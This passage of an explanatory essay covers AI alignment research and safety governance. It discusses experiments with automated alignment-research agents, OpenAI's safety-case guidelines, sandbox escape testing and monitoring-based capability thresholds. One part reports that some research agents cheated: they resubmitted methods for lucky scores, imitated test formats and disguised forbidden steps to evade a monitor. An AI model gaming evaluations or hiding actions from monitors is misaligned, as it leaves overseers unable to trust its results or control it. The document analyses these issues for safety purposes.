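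Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six people's proposals closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating even the fairer figure as a direct comparison. The agents could see their scores and try again, but the people could not improve their ideas after submitting them. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and resources, might have had better ideas than these 28 people.

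The experiment shows that an AI can search through many ideas cheaply, but not that its ideas are better than a person's. The agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, not counting the graphics processors. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

A smaller experiment is closer to what OpenAI proposed in 2022, because the AI doing the research was slightly weaker than the one it corrected. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, while Anthropic's full training closed 72%. That is impressive, though the early version had already had some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten faults.

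The researchers also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a better score by chance. Others imitated the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden step to evade the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents made little effort to avoid detection.

The study supports the claim that AI can do alignment research when people already have good tests for the problem. Several tests were necessary, because agents that optimized for only one found methods that didn't work more generally. Chen and colleagues chose faults with public tests, and they contrast these with problems such as eliciting latent knowledge. In the diamond example, the human simulator passes every test that people know how to write, so an agent working on that problem could get a perfect score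 with the wrong solution. The study's broader title on the blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits the useful qualifier "well-characterized".

An earlier experiment came closer to the harder problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents did better than human researchers. But people had chosen the measure of success in advance, so the result doesn't show that people could judge answers when no such measure exists.

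### From plans to safety cases

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) proposes to train AI with the help of other AIs that assist human judges, and to monitor and restrict the AI in case the training fails. Much of this depends on unfinished research. But the paper explicitly assumes that AI's general abilities won't jump suddenly without a large increase in computing power or research effort, and somebody could refute that assumption. Such a jump would count against the approach, because DeepMind relies on gradual progress to test its methods as it goes.

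A safety case must be more precise than a plan because it covers a particular system. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to provide structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls those an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

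The guidelines are quite specific about procedure. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they tell developers to:

- clean up training data so that it doesn't reward cheating
- track how often a model recognizes a test, and set a level that blocks further progress
- keep the program that scores the model from seeing its written reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to hide its thoughts
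- have AI models try to break out of the training environment, and close any gaps they find
- store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter

Several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. Training should also pause automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time.

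A critic can use these guidelines to catch a company breaking its own rules, for example by continuing to train a model after an alert goes unanswered. It is harder to say what would show that the guidelines themselves are inadequate. A developer could follow all of them and still produce a dangerous model, and OpenAI could then add another guideline, since it expects the list to change. The guidelines also cover only this kind of training, not what happens when people use the model.

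Individual claims in a safety case are much easier to refute. If the developer claims that a model can't reach the internet during training, one escape proves the claim false. Some of OpenAI's rules are also precise enough to check. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when an alert indicates a likely violation of critical security limits, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

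By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and then to public release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on security and isolation during research. This makes the current plan easier to attack than the 2022 one, because critics can test a sandbox but not an alignment method that nobody has discovered. OpenAI tests its own sandbox by having its strongest models try to escape.

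OpenAI has also shown that it will sometimes stop. In August 2026 it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. It paused training of its most capable models in September, and it held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions are better evidence that it will stop than a promise would be, but a critic can't tell from them how much evidence of alignment OpenAI needs before it starts again.

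### A limit without a number

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI didn't say where the thresholds should be. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the proposal a "high-level idea" and said that "the details will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

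A critic can already examine the proposed measure, perplexity, which would be used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it 1/5 has a perplexity of 5.

Suppose two models have the same perplexity, but one has also learned to reason step by step and can solve much harder problems. A threshold based only on perplexity would treat them alike wherever OpenAI set it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity misses this kind of improvement and is hard to compare between companies. The proposal's other evaluations might solve the problem, so the objection rules out relying on perplexity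 alone but doesn't break the whole proposal.

For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the safeguards to focus on whether people can monitor the model. A model that writes down its intention to cheat, for example, is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Researchers could test this by getting a model to cheat many times and counting how often the monitor detects it, but somebody has to decide whether catching 90% of the attempts is enough or whether it should be 99.9%. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that Pachocki, in an essay on 22 November, called for developers to agree on the necessary improvements in monitoring before they cross each threshold. They would do well to agree on the required detection rate before they see the test results too, because a company that chooses the rate afterwards can always set it low enough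 to pass.
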